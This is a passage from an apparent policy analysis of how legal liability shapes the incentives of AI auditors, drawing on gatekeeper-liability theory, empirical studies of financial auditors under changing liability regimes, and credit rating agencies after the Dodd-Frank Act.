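Suppose courts required $0.45 million of checking and could tell whether the auditor had done it. If the $500 million auditor met the standard, it would expect to spend or lose $0.67 million in total, since it would owe nothing for the faults it still missed. If it ignored the standard, the total would be $0.71 million, the same as under strict liability. It would therefore meet the standard and find 89 per cent of faults instead of 73 per cent. The last few dollars of required checking are unusually valuable to the auditor because they free it from damages altogether.

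Courts could undermine this by setting the standard too high. If they required the full $0.64 million, meeting the standard would cost the auditor $0.88 million, and the auditor would do better to spend $0.26 million and sometimes pay damages. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* models auditors with different abilities and has a similar result. When the prescribed quality of audits rises, some of the less skilled auditors do worse audits.

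An auditor may spend too little simply because it is unsure what courts will require. If the $500 million auditor thought that $0.45 million and $0.64 million were equally likely to be the standard, it would again spend only $0.26 million. With different numbers, it might instead overspend to be safe. The $50 million auditor would ignore all of these standards, since its expected damages are only $0.1 million. Uncertainty about the standard is a serious problem for AI auditors because their profession has hardly any settled standards.

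A rule that punished only deliberate lies would discourage auditors from checking. An auditor that never looked for faults could not knowingly hide one, so it would owe nothing, while an auditor that looked might find a fault that it then had to report or conceal. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would come close to this rule for catastrophes, although an IVO that never looked could still lose its licence.

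Partnoy prefers strict liability mainly because arguing about carelessness is expensive. The Securities and Exchange Commission tried to clarify what counts as a reasonable investigation of a share offering by listing relevant circumstances in its Rule 176, but Partnoy knew of no court that had dismissed a section 11 claim based on that rule. He also thinks the reasonable-investigation defence encourages law firms to bill for long investigations of doubtful value.

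Partnoy reports that Kraakman thought strict liability would deter gatekeepers too much, and describes the fear that gatekeeping might become so costly that nobody would do it. To address this, Partnoy proposes that each gatekeeper agree in advance to pay a disclosed percentage of any damages the company pays, subject to a legal minimum such as its fee or 1 to 5 per cent. Gatekeepers could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful, and they would compete over how much liability they were willing to accept.

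In the Tarn example, Partnoy's illustrative share of 10 per cent would come to $100 million if Tarn paid the full $1 billion. The auditor's expected penalty would be $2 million, still less than the $2.5 million it expects to lose by reporting a fault. If removing the defence doubled the chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would rise to $4 million, and the auditor would report faults but still not look for them. To make it look, the percentage would have to be considerably higher, and Tarn would have to stay solvent, since Partnoy's gatekeepers share only what the company actually pays.

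Other proposals would base the penalty on the auditor's size. Huang describes one by John Coffee, a scholar of securities law, under which a gatekeeper that breached its duties would pay a penalty based on its annual revenue. A large accounting firm would pay more than a small evaluator, and the penalty would be limited for both.

The way courts calculate damages also affects the people who rely on the audit. King and Schwartz (2000) ran a laboratory test of a model that Rachel Schwartz had published in 1997. They tested two liability rules, strict liability and negligence, and two measures of damages. Under one measure the auditor pays the investor for the money lost, and under the other the damages do not depend on how much was invested.

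Suppose a fund is considering investing another $10 million in Tarn. It has a 90 per cent chance of getting back $11 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything because the audit was wrong. The expected return is $9.9 million, so the investment is not worth making. But if the auditor must refund the whole loss, the expected return rises to $10.9 million and the fund will probably invest. If the damages were a fixed sum, the fund would bear the risk on the additional $10 million itself. A rule that makes the auditor check more carefully can therefore still encourage investors to be careless. Kraakman and Partnoy mostly leave this problem aside in their arguments about gatekeepers.

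### Warnings that protect the auditor

Real evidence is often ambiguous. Suppose Tarn's auditor has finished its tests and thinks the disclosure is false with probability *r*. A clean report risks damages only if the disclosure is false, but an adverse report may lose the client either way. The auditor will report against Tarn if *r*·*hq*·min(*D*, *W*) is more than *sF*. For the auditor worth $500 million, this means when *r* is above 25 per cent.

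Suppose also that wrongly holding back a sound model costs Tarn and its customers $20 million. Since the expected harm from a false disclosure is $50 million, an adverse report would be better for society when *r* is above about 29 per cent. The auditor's threshold happens to be close to that. But if a court could make an auditor pay $2.6 billion, which would produce the right amount of checking, the auditor would report against Tarn whenever *r* was above 5 per cent. Of the disclosures it rejected with *r* just above 5 per cent, about 19 in 20 would be true.

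Damages for missed faults therefore cannot easily lead the auditor to make both decisions well. Making the auditor also pay for false alarms could help, but it would give the auditor another reason to keep quiet about real faults.

Other gatekeepers have been overcautious in this way. Governments penalise banks that handle laundered money, and Huang describes how banks have pulled out of Caribbean countries rather than risk being penalised. The people who lose their bank accounts bear much of the harm. A bank may also become stricter so that criminals will go to a competitor, but the extra strictness costs money and doesn't necessarily prevent any crime. If an AI auditor became known for being strict, risky developers might similarly hire someone else.

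Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed that gatekeepers report suspicions to a regulator early and receive immunity in return. A suspicion is easier to report than a proven fault, and the immunity gives a gatekeeper less reason to avoid learning about problems. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, supports the proposal but finds it hard to decide how much immunity to give. If Tarn's auditor became fully immune by telling the regulator in the first week that it was worried about the filters, it would have much less reason to investigate them afterwards. But if the immunity covered very little, the auditor might be worse off for reporting, since a court could treat its suspicion as a red flag that it should have pursued.

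Liability also affects who buys an audit. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) argues that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover the damages they may owe, and that the higher price may drive away only law-abiding clients. Suppose one developer in ten is hiding a fault. The auditor cannot tell which one, but expects to pay $10 million in damages for it, so it adds $1 million to every developer's fee. A clean report is worth $0.8 million to each honest developer and $4 million to the dishonest one, so only the dishonest one still buys an audit. The auditor would then have to charge that developer $10 million, which it will not pay, and the market collapses.

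Hamdani recognises that liability also makes gatekeepers monitor their clients, which works in the opposite direction. In the Tarn example, an auditor that found 73 per cent of faults would turn away many of the dishonest developers. So Hamdani's worry applies mainly where damages are high and faults are hard to find. It also depends on whether honest developers can go without an audit. They can in California, but large developers covered by the Illinois law cannot, so they will have to pay the higher price.

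### What happens to the developer's own care

Although Tarn wrote the false disclosure and built the model, there may be reason to make the auditor pay too if Tarn cannot cover all the harm. In *Holding Platforms Liable* (2024), Hua and Spier study a platform, such as an online marketplace, that connects firms with users and can audit the firms. If the firms are fully liable for the harm they cause and can pay for all of it, the platform does not need to be liable. But if they cannot pay in full, making the platform liable for the remainder gives it more reason to audit them.

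The same reasoning applies fairly well to Tarn. If Tarn had to pay for every injury, it would want its auditor to find faults, and it would be foolish to drop an auditor for finding them. Some AI developers are now rich enough to pay $1 billion, but a pandemic could cost vastly more than any of them owns. Tuch thinks gatekeeper liability is very hard to justify to sceptical policymakers, because its supporters have to show that adding it to company and individual liability deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives.

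If the auditor pays part of the damages Tarn would otherwise pay, Tarn may take less care. Suppose Tarn can pay the full $1 billion, victims always win against it, and its auditor finds 73 per cent of faults. Tarn could spend $0.5 million to halve the chance that its disclosure is false. That would prevent about $0.67 million of expected harm, so Tarn would do it if it had to pay all the damages. But if the auditor paid half of them, Tarn would save only $0.33 million and would probably not spend the money.

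Feess and Nell (1998) modelled this problem with a manager and an auditor whose efforts nobody else can observe. They say it is well known that no liability rule can make both behave efficiently without punitive damages. Their solution combines strict liability with contingent audit fees and fairly priced insurance. But Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2025), by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, finds a similar trade-off in a model of a developer and a professional who uses its AI system. The developer can secretly invest in making the system more accurate. The professional can pay to double-check an answer, which may reveal an error, before deciding whether to do something that might injure a third party. Making the professional liable gives them the right incentives to check, but removes the developer's reason to invest in accuracy.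 The paper concludes that the professional is worth holding liable only if they would otherwise fail to check when checking is important. It also finds that better checking can make the AI system less accurate, since the developer invests less. The model has no auditor, but Tarn might likewise take less care if it expected an auditor to catch its mistakes.

Some evidence from financial auditing supports this. *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, by Park and several colleagues, examines American states that rejected a rule about the client's own negligence between 2000 and 2015. Rejecting the rule increased clients' legal risk relative to their auditors'. Clients then paid higher audit fees and had to correct their published accounts less often. The researchers interpret this as clients demanding better audits when they have more at stake. Fewer corrections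 could also mean that fewer errors came to light, though the higher fees make that less likely.

Auditors may also rely on each other. Tuch pointed out in an earlier article, *Multiple Gatekeepers*, that scholars had generally imagined a single gatekeeper, whereas lawyers, bankers and accountants all work on the same large transaction. According to Huang, gatekeepers who share liability may each leave the work to the others. An AI developer may have an embedded evaluator, a certification body and a compliance auditor, each of whom could assume that another had looked at the filter logs.

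### Reputation as a substitute

Linda DeAngelo, whose definition of audit quality the model follows, also argued in 1981 that larger auditors have a stronger reason to be honest. An auditor caught hiding one client's faults can lose the fees it earns from its other clients, and a larger auditor has more such fees to lose. On this view, auditors might be accurate even if nobody could sue them.

To add reputation to the Tarn example, suppose the $50 million auditor would lose all its other clients if the harm happened. It would report a fault if those clients were worth more than $30 million (six clients as valuable as Tarn), and look for one if they were worth more than $70 million (fourteen such clients). Twelve companies had a published safety framework in May 2025, so an auditor that worked only for such companies would struggle to have fourteen other clients. A large accounting or consulting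 firm would easily have enough, provided its bank and retail clients cared about a bad AI audit.

In *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* (1998), Stephen Choi argues that contracts alone should often give certifiers enough reason to signal quality honestly and to invest in screening, although he accepts that markets can fail. Partnoy also cites Victor Goldberg, who thought that auditors' reputations made liability to third parties unnecessary.

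Partnoy thinks that legal scholars have trusted reputation too much. Many of them assume that companies will lie to investors when lying is profitable, so it is strange to assume that gatekeepers will not. A gatekeeper that can earn $5 by declaring that a $25 security is worth $50 may rationally sacrifice some of its reputation if it expects to lose less than $5 in future fees. Employees who receive annual bonuses may be even more tempted than the firm.

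An auditor also has less reason to check carefully if errors take a long time to come out. A gatekeeper that expects to leave the business soon has little reason to protect its reputation, and Partnoy adds that high interest rates make distant losses seem smaller. Delay weakens the effect of damages too. If the $500 million auditor had to pay only after five years and discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, it would spend about $0.12 million on checks and find 46 per cent of faults instead of 73 per cent.

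Partnoy's most important condition is that buyers must eventually be able to see whether the gatekeeper was right. If they cannot, dishonest gatekeepers keep their reputations and honest ones gain nothing from their extra work. Tarn's customers might eventually learn whether the filters were running, but they may never learn whether an auditor was right to call a risk acceptable.

*Intermediaries Revisited* reports that even the most established certifiers have repeatedly faced allegations that include laxity, collusion and self-dealing, although in theory their reputations should keep them honest. Partnoy's explanation is that some gatekeepers profit from "regulatory licenses", his term for valuable rights that the law creates. A company that needs a certain kind of approval to comply with the law will pay for it even if nobody trusts the approval. The Illinois audit requirement could therefore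 bring clients even to an auditor that nobody trusted.

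## Are financial auditors more accurate when they face more liability?

In theory, liability for errors gives an auditor a reason to look harder, but also a reason to warn too often. Financial auditing is a good place to see which happens, because legislators and courts have raised and lowered accountants' liability many times. In most studies of these changes, auditors report more problems when they face more liability. It is less certain that their reports also become more accurate, because few researchers have checked how many of the extra warnings were right.

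### How researchers judge an audit

Outsiders cannot see how hard an auditor looked, so researchers rely on what auditors and their clients publish. They often use the going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that a client may not survive the coming year, because they can compare it with what happened to the client. An auditor can miss a failure by not warning about a client that goes bankrupt (a "Type II error") or raise a false alarm by warning about a client that survives (a "Type I error").

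Many studies count only the warnings, which can be misleading. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 financially weak clients, and 20 of them will go bankrupt within a year. The table shows three ways the auditor might respond to a tougher law.

| Auditor's response | Warnings | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Becomes more accurate | 50 | 5 | 35 |
| Becomes more cautious | 100 | 5 | 85 |
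| Warns more, but at random | 100 | 10 | 90 |

A researcher who counted only warnings would conclude that the more accurate auditor had not changed and that the other two had improved equally.

Something like the pattern in the last row does happen. *There's No Place Like Home* finds that American auditors outside the four largest firms were up to 6 per cent more likely to issue a first-time warning if such warnings had been relatively common in their state the year before. Auditors in those states raised more false alarms but did not miss fewer failures.

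Counting both false alarms and missed failures is better, but still imperfect. A company with a 40 per cent chance of failing surely deserves a warning, but it will probably survive, and the warning will then count as a false alarm. A missed failure may also mislead nobody. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes how the managers of the retailer Sears disclosed substantial doubt about its survival while its auditor, Deloitte, issued a standard clean opinion. Sears later filed for bankruptcy, so Deloitte's opinion counts as a missed failure, even though anyone who read the managers' statement had been warned.

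Other studies look at the client's accounts. Profits include *accruals*, sums that a company has earned or owes but has not yet received or paid. Managers have to estimate some of these, so they can inflate profits by being too optimistic. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales and assets, and call the rest "abnormal". Small abnormal accruals may mean that the auditor was strict, or that the formula predicts that company's accruals well. Strictness also doesn't make the accounts more accurate if it leads the client to understate its profits.

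Corrections of published accounts and proven frauds are closer to real errors, but somebody has to discover them first.

### America lowers auditors' liability, then raises it

Before 1995, an American auditor that shared the blame for investors' losses could owe all the damages if its client was bankrupt. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act limited most auditors' liability to their own share. If investors lost $100 million and a jury assigned the auditor 10 per cent of the blame, the auditor would now owe about $10 million, unless it had knowingly broken the law.

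Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, compared audit reports on bankrupt companies from before and after the Act. They found that auditors missed more failures afterwards, according to the literature review by Chang (2026) in *Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners' Audit Quality?* This is striking because part of the Act gave auditors more reason to warn of failure. It turned their professional duty to report on going concerns into a legal one, according to an article in the Journal of Accountancy (2001).

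The main weakness is that the Act applied to every auditor of public companies at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Companies that failed during the boom of the late 1990s may also have been harder to spot. Lee and Mande, whom Chang also cites, found that auditors became more tolerant of abnormal accruals after the Act. This makes the liability explanation more plausible, but their study has the same weakness.

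By 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission was arguing that a reduced threat of lawsuits could influence auditors (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002, *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*).

Two years later, after the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which increased auditors' responsibilities. Missed failures fell sharply, but Chang cites later work by Feldmann and Read that found they gradually returned to their old level while the Act was still in force. Auditors may have been reacting as much to the scandal and the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as to the new law. The Act also introduced public inspections of auditors, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of liability.

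### Stricter and more lenient states

Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, compared American states by how easily third parties can sue for negligence and how the law divides damages among several defendants. Auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions to financially distressed clients from high-liability states. The researchers also examined two sudden changes in the law on third-party claims, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects other differences between states.

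Chang objects that the research cannot show whether auditors became more accurate or just more cautious, because it counted warnings without separating correct ones from incorrect ones.

*The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, by Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, covers 3,107 observations of private property and casualty insurers' loss reserves from 1993 to 2004. Loss reserves are the money an insurer sets aside for claims it expects to pay. In states with stricter auditor liability, auditors made financially weak insurers set aside more. Larger reserves are more cautious, but this study also doesn't show whether they were more accurate. That would require comparing them with what the insurers eventually paid.

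### One company under two securities laws

Companies in different states may differ in many ways that researchers cannot measure. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008), in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees*, avoided this problem by comparing the same companies before and after they first sold shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the accounts in the prospectus, while later annual accounts fall mainly under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which exposes auditors to much less liability.

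Audited accruals were negative before the share sale and higher afterwards. So auditors approved more cautious profit figures under the harsher law, even though a company's owners would normally want profits to look high before a sale.

However, Section 11 also exposes the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares to liability, so they had their own reasons to avoid inflated accounts. Accruals may also change because the company has just raised a lot of money. Even if the auditor was responsible for the negative accruals, they are evidence of caution and not necessarily of accuracy, because the accounts may have understated profits.

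### When partners no longer risk their homes

Partners in a traditional audit firm can lose their savings and homes if the firm cannot pay a claim. In a limited liability partnership (LLP), partners generally risk only what they have in the firm, unless they did the careless work themselves. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, studied British firms that chose to become LLPs. They found no evidence that these firms then did worse audits, charged lower fees or lost market share. They measured audit quality by abnormal accruals and modified opinions, in which the auditor adds a warning, makes an exception or declines to approve the accounts. Chang cites a similar study of Japan, Chi and Pan (2021), which also found no significant effect.

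The change may have been too small. Claimants could still pursue the firm's assets and insurance, so a partner's home mattered only if a claim exhausted both. In the model of Tarn's auditor, reducing the auditor's wealth from $1.05 billion to $1 billion makes no difference when the harm is $1 billion.

Large audit firms and those facing more litigation risk were also more likely to switch to limited liability. This fits Dye's 1995 model, in which the wealthiest auditors gain the most from limited liability.

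Lennox and Li did find one change, a shift in the firms' clients towards riskier publicly traded companies. Auditors who face less liability may treat each client as before but accept clients they would once have refused. The shift also makes the main result harder to interpret, because riskier clients should receive more modified opinions. A steady rate could therefore hide some leniency if the analysis did not fully adjust for the extra risk.

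American investors seem to have thought limited liability mattered. Muzatko and colleagues (2004), also in Chang's review, found that companies going public had to sell their shares at a larger discount if their auditor was an LLP. Investors may have expected a worse audit, or expected to recover less from the auditor if something went wrong.

Results from China are different. Firth, Mo and Wong (2012), in *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism*, examined 5,007 audits of listed companies from 2000 to 2004, when some Chinese audit firms had unlimited liability and others had limited liability. Those with limited liability reported less conservatively. Audit firms also issued fewer modified reports after they switched to limited liability. This is better evidence than a comparison between different firms, although the firms chose when to switch. Firth and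 colleagues describe the effect as a loss of conservatism, which could mean either worse audits or fewer unnecessary warnings.

*Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) covers the same years but looks at fraud by clients. Fraud was more likely among clients of the limited-liability firms, so their auditors may have missed or tolerated more of it. But the partnerships with unlimited liability audited only 10 to 15 per cent of listed companies, and a company that planned a fraud might have chosen an auditor with less to lose. That would produce the same pattern even if both kinds of auditor worked equally hard.

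From 2010 the Chinese government required all audit firms to become limited liability partnerships. This removed the cap on what a negligent auditor could lose, so it increased liability in China, although the same legal form had protected partners in Britain. *Legal liability, government intervention, and auditor behavior* (He, Pan and Tian) found that auditors then issued more modified and going-concern opinions, did more to stop clients manipulating profits, and charged higher fees. Because the change was compulsory, the result probably does not come from careful firms choosing a stricter form, but it is still hard to separate from other changes in China over the same period.

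### Chinese courts start making auditors pay

Under Chinese rules, auditors had been liable to investors since 2003, but many courts would not hear a case until a regulator had punished somebody or a criminal court had convicted them. In August 2017, a Shanghai court held the audit firm BDO China jointly liable with its client Shanghai DZH, which had inflated its 2013 profits by about 121 million yuan. This meant BDO could have to pay the investors' whole loss if DZH did not.

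*Joint and several liability, litigation preconditions and audit quality* compares 2016 with 2017 for listed companies, excluding BDO's clients because BDO might have improved its work to repair its reputation. Other auditors had mainly learned that courts would now make them pay. In 2017, they gave fewer clean opinions to companies with above-median accruals, and their clients' abnormal accruals fell. Both changes were larger in the four provinces where some courts had allowed investors to sue without an earlier penalty or conviction.

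The measure based on clean opinions is rather crude. By definition, about half of the companies have above-median accruals, and 48.5 per cent of the whole sample had such accruals and received a clean opinion. Auditors therefore approved about 97 per cent of the accounts that this measure treats as risky, so they evidently did not usually see large accruals as a problem. The provincial comparison is more convincing, but the four provinces are also relatively developed, and two years of data cannot rule out many other explanations.

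By January 2018 investors were claiming more than 380 million yuan in the DZH case, about a tenth of BDO's annual revenue. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei, a drug company, to pay investors 2.459 billion yuan (about $385 million) for false accounts. China Justice Observer's *Trial Judgement of China's First Ever Securities Class Action Suit* reports that the case covered more than 50,000 investors and that the court also held the audit firm and the accountant who signed the accounts liable. The firm, Guangdong Zhengzhong Zhujiang, was jointly liable for the entire sum and lost its certification in July 2022.

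Over the seven trading days around the ruling, shares in clients of five audit firms with similar lawsuits pending did about 0.6 percentage points worse than other shares. Investors did not respond as if they expected better audits. The gap was smaller when the auditor had more revenue, so investors were probably worried that these auditors could go bankrupt, leaving nobody to claim against. But share prices over a few days cannot show whether auditors later did better work.

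The law behind the Kangmei case offers some evidence about whether liability increases auditors' effort. Since March 2020, China's revised Securities Law has included investors in certain group lawsuits unless they opt out, and has presumed that auditors are at fault unless they prove otherwise. *Litigation Risk and Key Audit Matter Disclosures* (2025) finds that audit fees and hours rose after the law took effect. Hours are close to spending on checks in the model of Tarn's auditor. However, some of the extra time may have gone into documenting the work in case of a lawsuit, and the pandemic disrupted audits in the same year.

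### Auditors who have been through a lawsuit

A lawsuit affects some auditors much more than others, so researchers can compare them. Chang summarises two American studies. Schmidt (2009) found that after investors sued an office of an audit firm, its other clients reported smaller profit-increasing abnormal accruals and its audits took longer. Lennox and Li, in a second paper in 2014, found that clients of a sued firm became less likely to misstate their accounts. The effect was stronger at the office involved than at the firm's other offices.

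Chang's own study is the most useful here because it counts both missed failures and false alarms. In Taiwan, two partners sign each public company's audit report and are personally liable for it, so Chang could follow individual partners. The sample covers financially distressed public companies from 1999 to 2023, with 27,888 annual audits of companies that did not go bankrupt in the following year and 233 of companies that did.

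Auditors wrongly warned about 780 (roughly 3 per cent) of the companies that survived, and failed to warn about 132 (57 per cent) of those that went bankrupt. Only about one warning in nine was followed by a bankruptcy.

Before investors sued them, audit partners missed about as many client failures as their colleagues did, but they missed fewer after the lawsuit. Chang's percentages imply that, after being sued, these partners warned about 17 of 29 failing clients (59 per cent), compared with 84 of the other 204 failing clients in the sample (41 per cent). The raw difference is only marginally significant, and with three fewer warnings, the 59 per cent would have been 48 per cent. The improvement becomes statistically significant once Chang adjusts for differences between auditors and between clients.

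The sued partners did not improve simply by warning more clients. Their false alarm rate was already higher than other auditors' before the lawsuit (3.5 per cent against 2.4 per cent) and did not change significantly afterwards. If they had only become more cautious, it should have risen.

Luck is probably not the main reason the sued partners looked better later, although a group selected for a bad result often improves by chance. Chang left out the companies that had caused the lawsuits, and the sued partners had not been unusually bad at spotting failures. Some of them stopped auditing, which could have left only the better ones, but Chang got similar results after limiting the sued group to partners who continued.

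The improvement came mainly from partners whose client in the lawsuit had gone bankrupt. They may have learned to recognise clients at risk of bankruptcy without getting better at the rest of their work. Tarn's auditor might likewise respond to a lawsuit about filters by checking every platform for filters, but still miss forged test scores.

The sued partners' firms as a whole also missed fewer failures, which Chang attributes to better quality controls. The study covers only lawsuits by a public investor-protection centre, which tends to bring cases that affect many investors. Smaller claims might have worried auditors less.

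### Putting a name on the report

Illinois will require a signature from lead auditors. In Taiwan, a similar signature carries personal liability, but elsewhere it may work mostly by putting the partner's reputation at risk.

Carcello and Li (2013) found that after Britain required the partner in charge of an audit to sign in their own name, clients' abnormal accruals fell, and auditors issued more qualified opinions and charged higher fees. This looks like stricter auditing, but the financial crisis happened around the same time and gave auditors other reasons to be strict.

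American partners seem to have moved in the opposite direction. In 2015 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of listed companies, adopted rules that require firms to disclose the partner's name on a separate form. Buslepp and McCarthy found that auditors then became less likely to issue going-concern opinions. The researchers see this as consistent with partners caring more about their reputations. If most of the missing warnings would have been false alarms, the audits became more accurate. But partners whose names clients can look up might also issue fewer warnings in order to be known as easy to work with.

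The Illinois law does not penalise auditors, so its signature rule is more like the American disclosure rule than Taiwan's system, unless the signer has to pay damages in an ordinary lawsuit.

### What auditors expect from a court

Liability can only change an auditor's work through what the auditor expects a court to do. Peecher and Zhou (2025) argue in *Why Auditors Need to Think Like Litigators for Risk Management* that auditors systematically underestimate the risk of litigation because they do not understand everything that affects it.

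How often an auditor expects to pay for harm could greatly affect its accuracy. The $500 million auditor in the Tarn example finds 73 per cent of faults when it knows it will have to pay in 40 per cent of the cases where harm occurs. If it thought it would have to pay in 20 per cent of those cases, it would spend only about $45,000 on checking and find 20 per cent of faults.

Auditors may also have good reason to think that extra care will not protect them. Chang cites Kadous (2000), which found that high audit quality is not enough to prevent lawsuits when a client fails. Other studies in Chang's review found that a going-concern opinion can reduce what an auditor pays, and that auditors are more likely to be sued when a client has overstated its finances. Auditors may therefore find it cheaper to protect themselves by issuing a warning than by doing a better audit.

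Detailed rules can have a similar effect. Chang also describes a study of private Belgian companies in 2001 and 2002, in which Carcello and colleagues found that auditors missed fewer failures but raised more false alarms under a rules-based standard.

### Where the results conflict

Researchers disagree most about whether liability improves the client's accounts. Three results in Chang's review illustrate the problem:

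- Al-Hadi and colleagues (2023) found that companies had to correct their accounts less often in states where auditors faced more liability.
- Chy and colleagues (2021) found that when a state increased auditors' liability, companies became more likely to get bank loans, and the average loan was larger.
- Li, Qi and Zhang (2024) used the political leanings of federal judges to measure the risk of being sued. Where there were more liberal judges, auditors issued more going-concern opinions and charged more, but the quality of clients' accounts was no different.

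The result about corrections is the best evidence of the three that liability makes auditors more accurate. But states that are strict with auditors may also be strict with companies, so some of the improvement may come from clients that face more legal risk themselves, as Park and colleagues' results suggest. The result about bank loans is ambiguous, since a bank might lend more because it trusts the accounts or because it can now sue the auditor. The study of judges looks more like evidence of caution than of accuracy, and clients pay for that caution.

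Comparisons between countries conflict too. Francis and Wang (2008) found that clients of the four largest audit firms reported higher-quality earnings in countries with more litigation risk. But according to Chang, Choi and colleagues (2008) did not find the pattern in audit fees that would be expected if litigation risk were the cause.

Differences in how much liability changed probably explain part of the disagreement. British firms that became LLPs still had a lot to lose, while the Chinese reforms and judgments exposed auditors to claims that could bankrupt them. The effect also depends on whether liability makes auditors search harder or just report more of what they already suspect. Longer audits after lawsuits in America and more audit hours in China suggest at least some extra searching. Most of the other results concern only what auditors wrote, or the quality of accounts, which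 clients also helped to improve.

There is therefore fairly strong evidence that liability makes financial auditors more willing to give bad news, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate. The American studies of bankrupt companies show that auditors missed fewer failures when liability rose and more when it fell, but they do not settle what happened to false alarms. Chang's study counts both kinds of error and its result is encouraging, but that result depends on 29 audits of companies that were about to fail.

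## What happened when credit rating agencies became easier to sue?

In July 2010 the US Congress made credit rating agencies easier to sue. The agencies responded by refusing to let borrowers quote their ratings in the documents that carried the most liability. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found that the agencies also rated corporate bonds more harshly, with no sign of becoming more accurate. Rating agencies' work is closer than financial auditing to judging whether an AI model's risk is acceptable, because the agencies predict whether a borrower will repay, while auditors mostly check what has already happened.

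### Paid by the borrower and protected by free speech

Ratings run from AAA for the safest debts to D for those in default. A rating of BBB− or better is "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative". Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the ratings market. They have charged borrowers instead of investors since the 1970s, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share reports without paying.

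A borrower can also choose its rater. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid raters to grade them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that a bank whose security did not get an AAA rating would take it to a more compliant rater. He expects AI developers to shop among licensed IVOs in the same way.

Investors who lost money could rarely recover it from a rater. Raters argued that a rating was an opinion, protected as free speech under the First Amendment. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, investors then had to prove that the rater knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and most cases failed before trial. A default alone does not prove that the rater did either.

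Rule 436(g) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave raters a second protection by exempting them from section 11, which requires experts named in a registration statement to prove that they investigated properly. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts pointed out to the SEC that this exemption had lasted from 1982 to 2010.

### The Dodd-Frank Act and the Ford letter

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 weakened both protections. An investor suing for securities fraud could now meet the requirement to plead a guilty state of mind by showing that the rater had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security reasonably, or to verify the facts behind its rating with third parties. Ordinary carelessness was still not enough, but investors no longer had to show that the rater disbelieved its own forecast.

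Congress also repealed Rule 436(g), effective 22 July 2010. A borrower could now quote a rating in its registration statement only if the rater consented to be named as an expert. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reports that S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller rater, DBRS, withdrew their ratings from public offering documents.

This caused a crisis in the market for asset-backed securities, which are repaid from a pool of loans. SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose a security's rating if the sale depended on it. The law firm Sheppard Mullin called the result a catch-22, because sellers had to publish ratings that no rater would let them publish. Ford's finance company had to halt a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans.

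On the day the repeal took effect, the SEC's staff gave way and told Ford that they would not recommend action against sellers of asset-backed securities who left the ratings out. Ford went ahead with the sale. The relief was due to end in January 2011, but raters still refused their consent, and the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), a letter of 23 November, extended it "pending further notice". More than eleven years later, Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) asked the SEC to withdraw it. Frank Partnoy, who favours strict liability for gatekeepers, was among the signers.

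The SEC gave no such relief for corporate bonds, but raters avoided liability there too by refusing consent. The repeal therefore provides almost no evidence about whether section 11 would make raters more accurate. It shows that experts can escape a liability rule that depends on their consent, especially if the market cannot function without them.

### Harsher ratings of corporate bonds

Raters could not avoid the easier pleading standard by withholding consent. To see how they reacted, Dimitrov and colleagues collected 26,625 ratings of American corporate bonds, excluding those of financial companies. Of these, 18,606 dated from January 2006 to the passage of the Act, and 8,019 from then to May 2012.

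If liability made raters more careful, their ratings should have predicted defaults better, and markets should have reacted more strongly to rating changes. If it made them defensive, they should have given lower ratings and raised more false alarms, and investors should have taken less notice of downgrades. A false alarm here means a speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year.

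| Measure | All industries | Industries where Fitch had the smallest market share |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating after the Act | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false alarm after the Act | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% before the Act, 0.65% after | 1.49% before the Act, 0.40% after |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.46% before the Act, 1.25% after | 2.98 percentage points smaller after the Act |

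The first two rows adjust for companies' finances. Odds 1.19 times as high would raise a 50 per cent chance of a speculative rating to 54 per cent. For an average bond, the chance of a false alarm rose by about 14 percentage points. Markets reacted to upgrades much as before.

The researchers explain this with a model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser who fears looking biased gives the safe advice regardless of the evidence. A rater that had just been blamed for inflated ratings could protect its reputation by downgrading a bond. Investors would realise that some downgrades were defensive and give less weight to all of them, so the rater's real information about risk would be lost. The law also encouraged lower ratings, since investors and the SEC rarely pursue a rater for being too pessimistic.

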